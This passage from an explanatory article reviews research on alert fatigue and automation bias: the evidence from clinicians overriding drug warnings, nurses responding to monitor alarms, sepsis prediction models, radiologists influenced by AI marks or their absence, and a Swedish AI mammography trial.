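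The students' lawyers want changes that rely less on people reading their messages. In the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert*, they propose that cancellations appear automatically in the police dispatch system and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone. Dispatchers would also tell officers when a report came from an AI alert, which would restore some of the uncertainty lost as the report was passed along. These changes could work well, but only if the caller mentions the camera, because a dispatcher who hears only about "a suspicious person with a weapon" wouldn't know there was an alert to check.

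The lawyers also propose that nobody be able to override a cancellation unless designated reviewers agree. That rule would probably have prevented the police response at Kenwood. But it could delay help if reviewers cancelled a real alert and a principal then recognised the gun, so it would need an exception for anyone who sees a weapon directly. A simpler change would be to print the word "cancelled" across the image as soon as the safety office rejects an alert. Anyone who opened the alert late or was sent a screenshot of it would then see that it had been cancelled, even after zooming in.

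## Hospital alerts: how clinicians come to dismiss them

School principals in Baltimore County seldom see a gun alert, but doctors and nurses may see several alerts for a single patient, and they dismiss most of them. Hospitals and clinics therefore supply much of the evidence that alerts can lead people to dismiss a threat rather than confirm it.

Researchers have studied drug-safety warnings most closely. When a doctor enters a prescription, software checks it against the patient's electronic record and displays a warning if, for example, the drug could interact with another one or the record lists an allergy to it. The doctor can change the prescription or override the warning, often by choosing a reason from a list.

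### What a high override rate means

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled results from earlier studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

Doctors can be right to override most warnings. If only five warnings in 100 call for a change, a doctor who judged every warning correctly would override 95. A doctor who overrode 80 might have acted on all five important warnings or on none.

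Many alerts are unhelpful because the software lacks information the doctor has. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the most common reasons doctors gave for overriding alerts were that they would monitor the patient and that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Other alerts malfunction. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one that was supposed to make hospital doctors check a new patient's medicines, but also appeared when an outpatient doctor opened the record.

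Doctors can also override a warning and still follow its advice. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013) examined 496 overrides of interaction warnings in primary care. For 43.9% of them, the doctor had chosen the reason "will monitor as recommended". Those who did monitor the patient followed the advice without changing the prescription. Conversely, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (2022) found that many physicians withdrew a prescription after a warning and then entered it again, so a simple count would wrongly record them as having accepted the warning.

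To find out whether overrides put patients at risk, researchers have pharmacists or doctors read the charts and judge whether each override was appropriate. In the 2013 study, reviewers judged 158 of the 496 overrides (32%) inappropriate, and 45 of these exposed the patient to a sharp fall in blood pressure. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 63% to 100% for allergy warnings and from 0% to 95% for interaction warnings. Reviewers within a study usually agreed with each other, so the wide range for interaction warnings probably reflects differences in the warnings and in each team's criteria.

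One of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered several types of warning in outpatient care between 2009 and 2011. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Type of warning | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Share of all warnings overridden inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Duplicate drug | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Drug interaction | 60% | 12% | 53% |
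| Kidney function | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Doctors overrode allergy warnings more often than drug interaction warnings, but made far fewer mistakes with them. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have focused on the wrong type of warning.

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, use a similar pattern to argue that high override rates don't prove alert fatigue. If doctors were dismissing everything out of weariness, they should override all types of warning at similar rates. Doctors who underestimate how dangerous interactions are need clearer warnings, and fewer warnings might not help them. The argument is limited because a doctor could recognise an allergy warning at a glance and dismiss it without reading which drug it concerned. Ray and colleagues found that only one of 22 systematic reviews had a working definition of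 alert fatigue. They propose measuring fatigue as a lasting drop in how often people respond appropriately, compared with a known starting point.

### Repetition, lack of time and relevance

Clinicians might dismiss alerts because they have become used to them, have no time to read them, or have correctly learned that most are useless. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) looked for signs of these causes in the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Each year, the typical clinician received about 4,200 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and nearly 1,000 drug warnings. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1% of the drug warnings.

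Clinicians who received more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in acceptance, so a clinician who received two more per visit than a colleague would accept about half as large a share. Acceptance also dropped by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no detectable difference.

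Once clinicians had overridden a drug warning, they overrode 99.9% of its repeats. This is not clear evidence of fatigue, because they had already made a decision and may have had no reason to change it. The rejected repeats lower a clinician's average acceptance rate even if the clinician reads every new warning carefully.

Ancker and colleagues tested desensitisation, the idea that people respond less to an alert as they get used to it, by following six newly introduced reminders. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, and patients who came in late in the season had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to establish whether desensitisation occurs, and people who already received thousands of alerts a year may have become desensitised before the study began. Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response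 rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

More recent evidence suggests such a decline is not inevitable. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians accepted 63% of the warnings, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 40% of the warnings for patients who had taken such a painkiller before. The study's totals imply that they accepted about 96% for those who had not.

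Desensitisation doesn't easily explain why clinicians responded so differently to the same kind of warning. They seem to have considered whether each warning gave them useful information about the particular patient. They may still have been wrong to override some warnings, because a patient who has coped with a few doses may not tolerate a longer course.

Lack of time is harder to rule out. Ancker and colleagues counted patients per year, which doesn't measure how rushed a clinician was when an alert appeared. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) mentioned time pressure and bad timing. One explained that alerts often appear when a clinician opens a patient's chart to do something specific, and the subject of the alert "is not a priority". The clinician may then dismiss an alert that they would have found useful ten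 minutes later.

Clinicians' knowledge probably also affects whether they dismiss alerts. In the New York clinics, nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept drug warnings, though they accepted only 0.9% of them. Ancker and colleagues suggest that physicians' greater training in pharmacology may make them more willing to disagree with the software.

### Nurses and bedside monitors

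Bedside monitors sound an alert, which hospital staff call an alarm, when a patient's heart rate, breathing or oxygen level goes outside set limits. A nurse who is out of the room has to walk back to check the patient, so researchers can measure how long the response takes.

Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 40 patients and 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. Reviewers classed an alert as actionable if it led, or should have led, to treatment or a bedside consultation. Only 12.9% of alerts about patients' conditions were actionable in intensive care, and 1% on a general ward.

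The researchers then measured how long nurses took to respond to potentially critical alerts when no clinician was in the room. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alerts the same patient had set off in the previous two hours. The table gives response times estimated by a statistical model.

| Recent non-actionable alerts | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
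| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The unmodelled times on the ward suggest that after many non-actionable alerts, nurses answered some alerts promptly and left others for nearly an hour, rather than slowing down on all of them. After 80 or more non-actionable alerts, they answered half of the next alerts within 8.3 minutes, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes after fewer than 30. But the slowest quarter took more than 57 minutes, compared with about 18 minutes after fewer than 30. The group with 80 or more included only 58 alerts, so a few patients could have produced much of the effect.

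These results look like the laboratory cry-wolf effect, but good judgement by nurses would also explain them. The earlier alerts came from the same patient, and a nurse who has just checked a restless baby with a loose sensor several times has good reason to think the next alert is false too. The study was also too small to adjust for differences between nurses or patients.

A larger study at the hospital, published in 2017, did not find the same effect. Researchers filmed 100 patients and 38 nurses for 551 hours, and the number of non-actionable alerts in the previous two hours made no difference to response time, according to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017). Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses responded faster if they had only one patient, if no family member was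 at the bedside or if the alert signalled a lethal heart rhythm. They became slightly slower with each hour of their shift, which suggests that tiredness or accumulated work plays some part.

Nurses with less than a year's experience also responded faster. Perhaps nurses learn over months or years, rather than hours, that most alerts don't matter. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that the researchers distinguished chronic from short-term alarm fatigue. Experienced nurses may also be better at telling which alerts can wait.

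### Predicting sepsis

A drug warning appears once, when a doctor prescribes the drug, but software that predicts sepsis recalculates each patient's risk throughout the hospital stay and can raise the same alert many times. Early treatment of sepsis can save lives, so hospitals want a warning before staff recognise the illness.

Epic, an electronic health records company, released a widely used sepsis model in 2018. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model scored the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) reports that, at the alert threshold, the model flagged 33% of the stays that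 involved sepsis, and 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. These figures imply that it flagged nearly a fifth of all stays.

Epic had reported better results. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers attributed the difference to Epic's reliance on billing codes to define sepsis. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor, so it could raise a patient's score after a clinician had already suspected an infection, when an alert was of little use.

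In 2022 Epic released a second version, which uses a more flexible machine-learning method and lets each hospital tune the model to its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues report in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) that 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. They compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. With thresholds set for a 60% hit rate, the new version's precision was 13% to 26%, depending on the health system, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. When the new version correctly flagged a patient, it typically did so 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

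These precision figures count each hospital visit once, but staff must deal with every alert. To catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours, they would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found a similar gap at three hospitals around Boston. The new version produced six false alerts for every true one when counted by hospital stay, and 24 when counted by individual prediction. A nurse's impression that the model is nearly always wrong could therefore be accurate even if the hospital's reports give a much higher precision.

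The true precision may be slightly lower than Wong and colleagues measured. They counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered antibiotics and a culture (a test for bacteria), among other criteria. An alert could therefore be counted as correct partly because it had prompted those orders. The researchers acknowledge this. The effect was probably small, because sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the hospitals switched to the new version.

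### Whether clinicians acted on sepsis alerts and patients benefited

Clinicians sometimes act on alerts that are usually wrong. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) describes two emergency departments where nurses received sepsis alerts and decided whether to involve a physician. The nurses passed on about 55% of the alerts, and those patients were more likely to receive antibiotics in time. Deaths fell after the departments introduced the system, but the study compared periods before and after, so other changes in care may have contributed.

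Randomised trials give better evidence, and *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) summarises two. In one trial of 598 emergency patients, staff saw a sepsis flag in the record and the system also notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3, and patients spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Much of the improvement may be due to the pharmacist, who could act if the doctor ignored the flag.

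In the other trial, at a hospital in Thailand, alerts increased the share of patients with sepsis who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time to antibiotics fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Staff already treated most patients quickly, so an alert could help only those they would otherwise have treated late.

A much larger study of a system called TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on the alert within three hours. But the study did not randomize which alerts clinicians answered. Clinicians may have answered fastest when the diagnosis was clear and left the confusing cases, which are harder to treat regardless of how clinicians respond to the alert.

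Overall, the evidence favours sepsis alerts, though it is weaker than one might expect from the number of studies. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts, but no clear difference in admissions to intensive care. Many newer systems have no such evidence. Of 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025), only three measured what happened to patients.

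Alerts can help patients even if most are false, because missing sepsis is much worse than checking a patient unnecessarily. At the 14.5% precision that Tuttle and colleagues calculated per hospital stay, a check is worthwhile if a missed case is at least six times as bad as an unnecessary check. At the 4% they found per prediction, it has to be at least 24 times as bad. In the hospitals that Wong and colleagues studied, between 7% and 12% of patients with sepsis died before discharge, so even a ratio of 24 seems easy to justify when the check is brief. A clinician who dismisses these alerts because nearly all are false may therefore be making the wrong decision, even if their estimate of the precision is correct.

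### Whether true alerts get lost among false ones

The bedside-monitor research is somewhat reassuring. In the 2017 study, only 50 of 11,745 alerts were actionable, or about one in 235. Nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to an alert, but less than one minute when it was actionable. The hospital concludes that the nurses were highly skilled at predicting which alerts would matter. They may have known which children were in danger, and the type of alert may also have helped, since a lethal heart rhythm triggers a different alert from a loose sensor.

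The nurses may have done somewhat worse than this result suggests. If the 2017 study used the same definition as the first one, an alert could count as actionable because someone had intervened. If a child's oxygen dropped for three minutes and recovered before the nurse arrived, the alert might not have counted, even though a faster nurse might have given oxygen. The definition also included cases where staff should have intervened, but reviewers could easily disagree about those. Fifty alerts are also too few to show how often nurses miss a rare emergency.

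The evidence that clinicians reject some alerts that matter is clearer for drug warnings. Poly and colleagues report that, in intensive care, adverse drug events followed 16.5 of every 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 of every 100 appropriate ones. This shows that the reviewers who classified the overrides could identify the dangerous ones. But false alarms may not have caused those overrides, since a doctor who underestimates a drug interaction might override a warning about it even if it were the only warning that day.

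Ancker and colleagues cite a chart review that addresses the question more directly. The only factor that experts found to predict inappropriate overrides of interaction warnings was the number of less important alerts the clinician had received at the same time. This would be expected if clinicians overlook true alerts when they receive many others. But patients who take many drugs set off more alerts and are also harder to treat, which could explain some of the mistakes.

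To test whether false alarms make clinicians miss true ones, a hospital could randomly give some clinicians fewer low-value warnings and compare how both groups handle the important ones. Override rates and chart reviews can only suggest such an effect.

### What cutting alerts has achieved

When a children's hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction warnings, pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, according to another study that Ancker and colleagues cite. Acceptance therefore doubled from 7% to 14%, but that could happen without pharmacists reading the warnings any more carefully. Suppose they accept 70 of 1,000 warnings and the hospital then removes 500 that they always override. If they go on accepting the same 70, their acceptance rate becomes 14%. The change would still spare them 500 interruptions, but to show that it also improved their attention, the hospital would have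 to find that they acted on more of the important warnings that remained.

Which warnings hospitals cut matters as much as how many. Poly and colleagues suggest starting with types that doctors usually override for good reason, such as allergy and duplicate-drug warnings. In the 44 studies O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, hospitals commonly filtered warnings by severity or used laboratory results and other patient information to decide which to show. Only five of the studies assessed clinical outcomes, so it is unclear how much these changes protect patients.

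Repeated warnings look safer to hide. After clinicians in New York overrode a drug warning once, they rejected 99.9% of its repeats, so hiding those repeats would remove almost no warnings that anyone accepts. But when clinicians had accepted the first warning, they also accepted about 42% of the repeats, so hiding all repeats would remove some that still influence prescriptions. Software would also need to show an overridden warning again if the patient's condition changed.

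Muting sepsis alerts for a fixed time is riskier because the patient's condition may be changing quickly. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one would substantially reduce their number but not make them more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the model's ability to tell which patients would develop sepsis fell almost to chance. They think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, and the mute then hides the true alert that follows. The simulation doesn't include what staff do after the first alert, though. A nurse who has already examined the patient and is watching for sepsis may not need a second one.

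## Reading scans with AI: wrong prompts and wrong silence

Researchers who study hospital alerts can rarely tell what a clinician would have done without the alert. This is easier to find out with radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans, because the same radiologist can read the same image with and without AI. A biopsy or a few years of follow-up also usually shows whether a woman had cancer at the time of her mammogram (a breast X-ray).

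Most radiologists also see every scan, including those the software doesn't mark. The AI can therefore mislead them by marking a harmless spot or by failing to mark a cancer. The second mistake, wrong silence, can lead radiologists to make omission errors like those in the cockpit studies.

### Advice in the form of a rating

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale on which higher numbers mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram and presented it as an AI system's. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. The group sizes in the table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

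| Radiologists | Correct ratings after right advice | Correct ratings after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns exaggerates the harm of wrong advice because it also includes the benefit of right advice. Nobody rated the mammograms without advice, so the two effects can't be measured separately. Suppose inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own. Right advice would then have raised their score by about 20 points, and wrong advice would have lowered it by about 40. A wrong rating may also be only one step too high rather than a missed cancer.

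Even so, the radiologists were a poor check on the advice. At these rates, the inexperienced group would rate about 62% of the last 40 mammograms correctly and the very experienced group about 71%. Someone who copied every suggestion without looking at the image would get 70% right.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a more recent experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI ratings, and finally with ratings and heatmaps that showed which areas had influenced the AI. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the ratings by one category. Radiologists followed 36.1% of the altered ratings when they saw the AI's rating first, and switched to the altered rating in 33.9% of cases when they recorded their own first.

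An independent first judgment therefore gave little protection here. Both rates fell to about 17% with heatmaps, but the heatmap session came last, after the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Trainee radiologists stuck to their first judgments more firmly in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026). Ten trainees rated 223 breasts and, four weeks later, saw their ratings again alongside the output of a real AI system. They changed only 9.7% of their ratings, 125 upwards and 91 downwards. The researchers had not planted errors in the AI's output, so there was presumably less bad advice to follow, and many of the AI's suggestions may have matched the trainees' first ratings.

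When the advice is a number, people can also go part of the way towards it. Psychologists call this anchoring when the number pulls them further than it should. A common measure is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then two weeks later with an AI's estimate. Their statistical model was based on the idea of weighting advice, in which someone who moves from 40% to 50% after seeing an AI estimate of 60% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The AI's estimate predicted the final answer almost as strongly as the expert's own first estimate did, and it had more influence when the experts had to hurry. Wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate at a rate of about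 7%. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

Giving the AI nearly equal weight is reasonable if the AI is about as accurate as the expert, and the experts' performance improved overall with AI. The model may also overestimate the AI's influence. An expert who made a second estimate without seeing the AI's number would still tend to be close to it, because both are estimates of the same thing. A group that estimated twice without AI would have shown how much of the agreement arises this way.

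### Cancers that the AI left unmarked

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) studied marks on the image instead of ratings. Ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read them again with commercial software that outlined any area it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion.

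The researchers chose many cases that the software had read wrongly. It had missed 14 cancers and marked harmless areas in 14 healthy women. It was right about the other 32 cases, 26 of which were cancers.

| Cases | Correct decisions without AI | Correct decisions with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women the AI wrongly flagged | 21% | 39% |

The median reader found ten of the 14 missed cancers alone, but only five or six with AI. All ten readers looked at the same images both times, so this is much more direct evidence of harm than the results of Dratsch and colleagues.

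The eye-tracking data suggest that the readers searched less thoroughly with AI. On cancers the AI had missed, they paused on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports that the researchers saw changes in visual search only when the AI was wrong.

However, the change seems too small to account for the missed cancers, since it amounts to a reduction of less than one pause over a 25-second reading. The readers may have skipped the crucial area, or they may have looked at it and dismissed it because the software had not marked it. Average rates of eye movement cannot show which happened.

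*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found a similar narrowing, but in this study the radiologists became more accurate overall with AI. They looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, which is efficient when the cancer is in one of the marked areas.

Averages also hide large differences between readers. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, three radiologists read chest X-rays with and without boxes drawn by software. On cases the software had missed, one radiologist's accuracy was 16.7% with the boxes and 66.7% without them, while the other two did slightly better with the boxes. The first radiologist had followed the software on 99% of the cases it got right, more than either of the others. The study included few cases that the software missed, but a hospital that looked only at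 its group average could overlook a reader like this.

### Why false marks led to fewer false alarms

With AI, Taib's readers became less likely to recall a woman (call her back for more tests) both when the AI had missed a cancer and when it had raised a false alarm. The second result is odd, because readers who trusted the AI's marks too much should have recalled more of the healthy women it wrongly flagged. Together, the results look like a stricter threshold for recall.

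An earlier experiment with software from the same company helps explain this. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) used mammograms from 758 women in a Swedish screening programme, half of whom had cancer. Three radiologists read them in pairs and discussed the suspicious ones, first without AI and then with it. The table compares their decisions with those of the original screening radiologists. d′ (discrimination) and c (the response threshold) are calculated from the recall rates.

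| Reading | Women with cancer recalled | Healthy women recalled | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.43 | +0.93 |
| Experiment without AI | 81% | 33% | 1.33 | −0.22 |
| Experiment with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.75 | +0.20 |

In the experiment without AI, the radiologists recalled far more women than the original readers had. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the set and unconsciously lowered their threshold for recall. They also lacked earlier mammograms for comparison, which probably explains some of the decline in their ability to tell which women had cancer.

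The AI's threshold came from ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, and its output moved the radiologists back towards that standard. With AI, the individual readers changed 168 assessments from suspicious to clear and only six in the other direction. About two-thirds of the changes to "clear" were right, but in the rest the reader dismissed a cancer. In nearly all of the 168, the reader had first rated the mammogram in the middle of a five-point scale of suspicion. The AI's reassurance seems to have mattered mostly when a reader had noticed something and was unsure about it.

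The same thing may have happened in Taib's experiment, where nearly two-thirds of the women had cancer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram that the software marked in three places, scoring two at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm without AI, but only two did with it. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues counted the software's output as positive only from a score of 40. A reader could reasonably take a "35%" mark to mean that the area was probably harmless, even though the experimenters counted it as a false alert.

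One example cannot show that this explains the whole result. The readers also always saw the AI in the second session, so familiarity with the test might have made them more cautious about recalling women. Taib's results are weak evidence that experienced readers are good at spotting an AI's false alarms, because the readers may have become less ready to recall anyone, which would also have made them miss more cancers.

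### What experience protects against

False marks had a very different effect on beginners in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine radiologists examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms, artery bulges that can burst. Ten scans had at least one false AI mark, often on a harmless loop in a blood vessel. The researchers first showed the radiologists five correct examples to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the original images.

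Without AI, the three least experienced radiologists were certain that there was no aneurysm in 63.3% of their ratings of the places the AI had falsely marked. With AI, this fell to 23.3%. For the three moderately experienced radiologists it fell from 60% to 46.7%, a difference that could easily be chance, and for the three most experienced it stayed at 63.3%. The least experienced radiologists also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of the false findings with AI, compared with nine without it.

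But the beginners gained the most from the AI's correct marks. Their hit rate rose from 69% to 100%, while the other groups were already above 90% without help. The beginners also correctly cleared fewer of the patients without an aneurysm, 66% instead of 81%, although this drop was not statistically significant. If both changes held in the general population, where about 2% of people have an aneurysm, the beginners would raise roughly 24 more false alarms for each additional aneurysm they found.

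Experience therefore seems to help people reject false marks. A specialist has seen many harmless vessel loops and can recognise one when the AI marks it. Each group had only three people, so the specialists' complete lack of change may be partly luck. In Pesapane's experiment, the most experienced pair of radiologists still followed 30.0% of the altered ratings when they saw the AI's rating first, compared with 41.7% for the least experienced pair.

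Wrong silence is harder to resist because no mark shows the specialist where to apply that knowledge. Taib's readers had years of practice and still missed many cancers they had found without AI. Kim and colleagues chose scans that the AI had marked, correctly or falsely, so they could not test whether their specialists would also overlook unmarked aneurysms. Many of those radiologists assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to find nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might miss.

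Experience may also protect specialists less as they come to rely on AI, so hospitals may not be able to count on it indefinitely. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, doctors who use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. In the three months before their centres introduced AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations. In the following three months, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. Differences in the patients or the season may explain the drop, so this is weak evidence that the doctors lost skill.

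### Wrong opinions from AI and from colleagues

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram. The second can check the first's reading just as someone checks an AI alert, so researchers can compare how people treat readings from a radiologist and from an AI.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms of 220 women after a first reader had marked anything suspicious. The researchers displayed all marks as identical boxes and randomly chose whether the first reader was an AI or a human and whether to tell the radiologists which it was.

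When the first opinions were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the opinion came from the AI rather than from a colleague. Most of this difference came from radiologists rejecting the AI's false marks. Sossavi and colleagues conclude that radiologists scrutinise an AI's opinions more closely than a colleague's.

That may be true, but the AI's errors may also have been easier to recognise. The second readers rejected 63% of its false marks on large, benign calcium deposits but only 21% of those on benign masses. In half of the cases, they also didn't know the source, so they couldn't have deliberately distrusted the AI. But telling them the source improved the odds of a correct final decision by about 40%, so knowing it probably contributed.

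The extra corrections did not make up for the AI's extra errors. The final decision was correct in 80.8% of cases when the AI read first and 85.0% when a human did. The AI found about as many cancers as the human first readers but correctly cleared only 71.5% of healthy breasts, compared with 84.5% for the humans. Second readers corrected 49% of all first readers' false alarms and 38% of their misses.

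People also seem to be about as vulnerable to incorrect advice from humans. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing the AI with another person would not necessarily solve the problem, because a verifier who sees a colleague's opinion first can follow that too.

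### Why readers follow some errors and reject others

Sánchez suggests that the form of the advice matters. A doctor can check a mark by looking at one spot, but checking a diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as reaching one independently. Nobody has tested this hypothesis directly, though it fits the difference between Dratsch's radiologists, who followed wrong ratings, and Taib's, who dismissed many false marks. It needs adjusting for beginners, who may look at the marked spot and still not know what they are seeing. The AI's silence takes the most work to check, because the reader has to search the whole image.

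Readers' expectations of the AI should matter too. Suppose six in 1,000 women at a screening clinic have cancer, and the AI marks 90% of cancers and 5% of healthy women. Only about one in 1,600 unmarked women has cancer. A radiologist who relaxes when the AI marks nothing will nearly always be right, and may not learn of a mistake for years.

That habit led to errors in Taib's test, which included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and only six healthy women whom it had correctly cleared, so silence was a poor sign of health. The readers may have relied on an attitude that would work well enough in a clinic. The 32-point loss shows how strongly silence can influence them, but in practice this influence would affect far fewer cancers because the AI would miss fewer. In an editorial that Hall quotes, the Vienna radiologist Paola Clauser warns that even experienced radiologists could fail to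 notice if a software update made a normally good AI worse.

Dratsch and colleagues encouraged trust in the AI by starting with ten correct ratings. After that, 30% of its ratings were wrong, but the radiologists weren't told the right answers, so they could hardly adjust. Following the AI's advice would have been more reasonable if the advice had stayed as accurate as it was at the start.

The consequences of a false alarm also differ between kinds of scan. Kim's radiologists agreed overwhelmingly that missing an aneurysm was worse than raising a false alarm, and a doubtful finding usually led to another MRI scan. Two said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI mark for legal reasons even if they doubted it. A radiologist who does this confirms the alert without being persuaded by it, and better training in reading scans would not change that.

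Breast screening programmes cannot follow up every doubtful finding. When Sossavi and colleagues adjusted their results to a realistic base rate, the readings that began with AI would have recalled 208 of every 1,000 women to find five or six cancers. The Swedish trial described below recalled about 22 per 1,000 in its AI group, according to Sánchez's summary of the interim results. Radiologists who work in screening are used to clearing nearly everyone, so they have to depart from their usual decision to act on a false mark, but not to clear a scan that the AI left unmarked.

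### The Swedish screening trial

A randomised trial in Sweden tested whether AI improves screening overall. Researchers assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results.

In the AI group, software first estimated each woman's risk. One radiologist then read the low- and intermediate-risk mammograms, and two read the high-risk ones, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The radiologists could also see the software's marks.

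| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Hit rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Sánchez reports that the AI also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. This study provides much stronger evidence about routine screening than any of the small experiments, because the radiologists were making real decisions about patients and cancer was as rare as usual.

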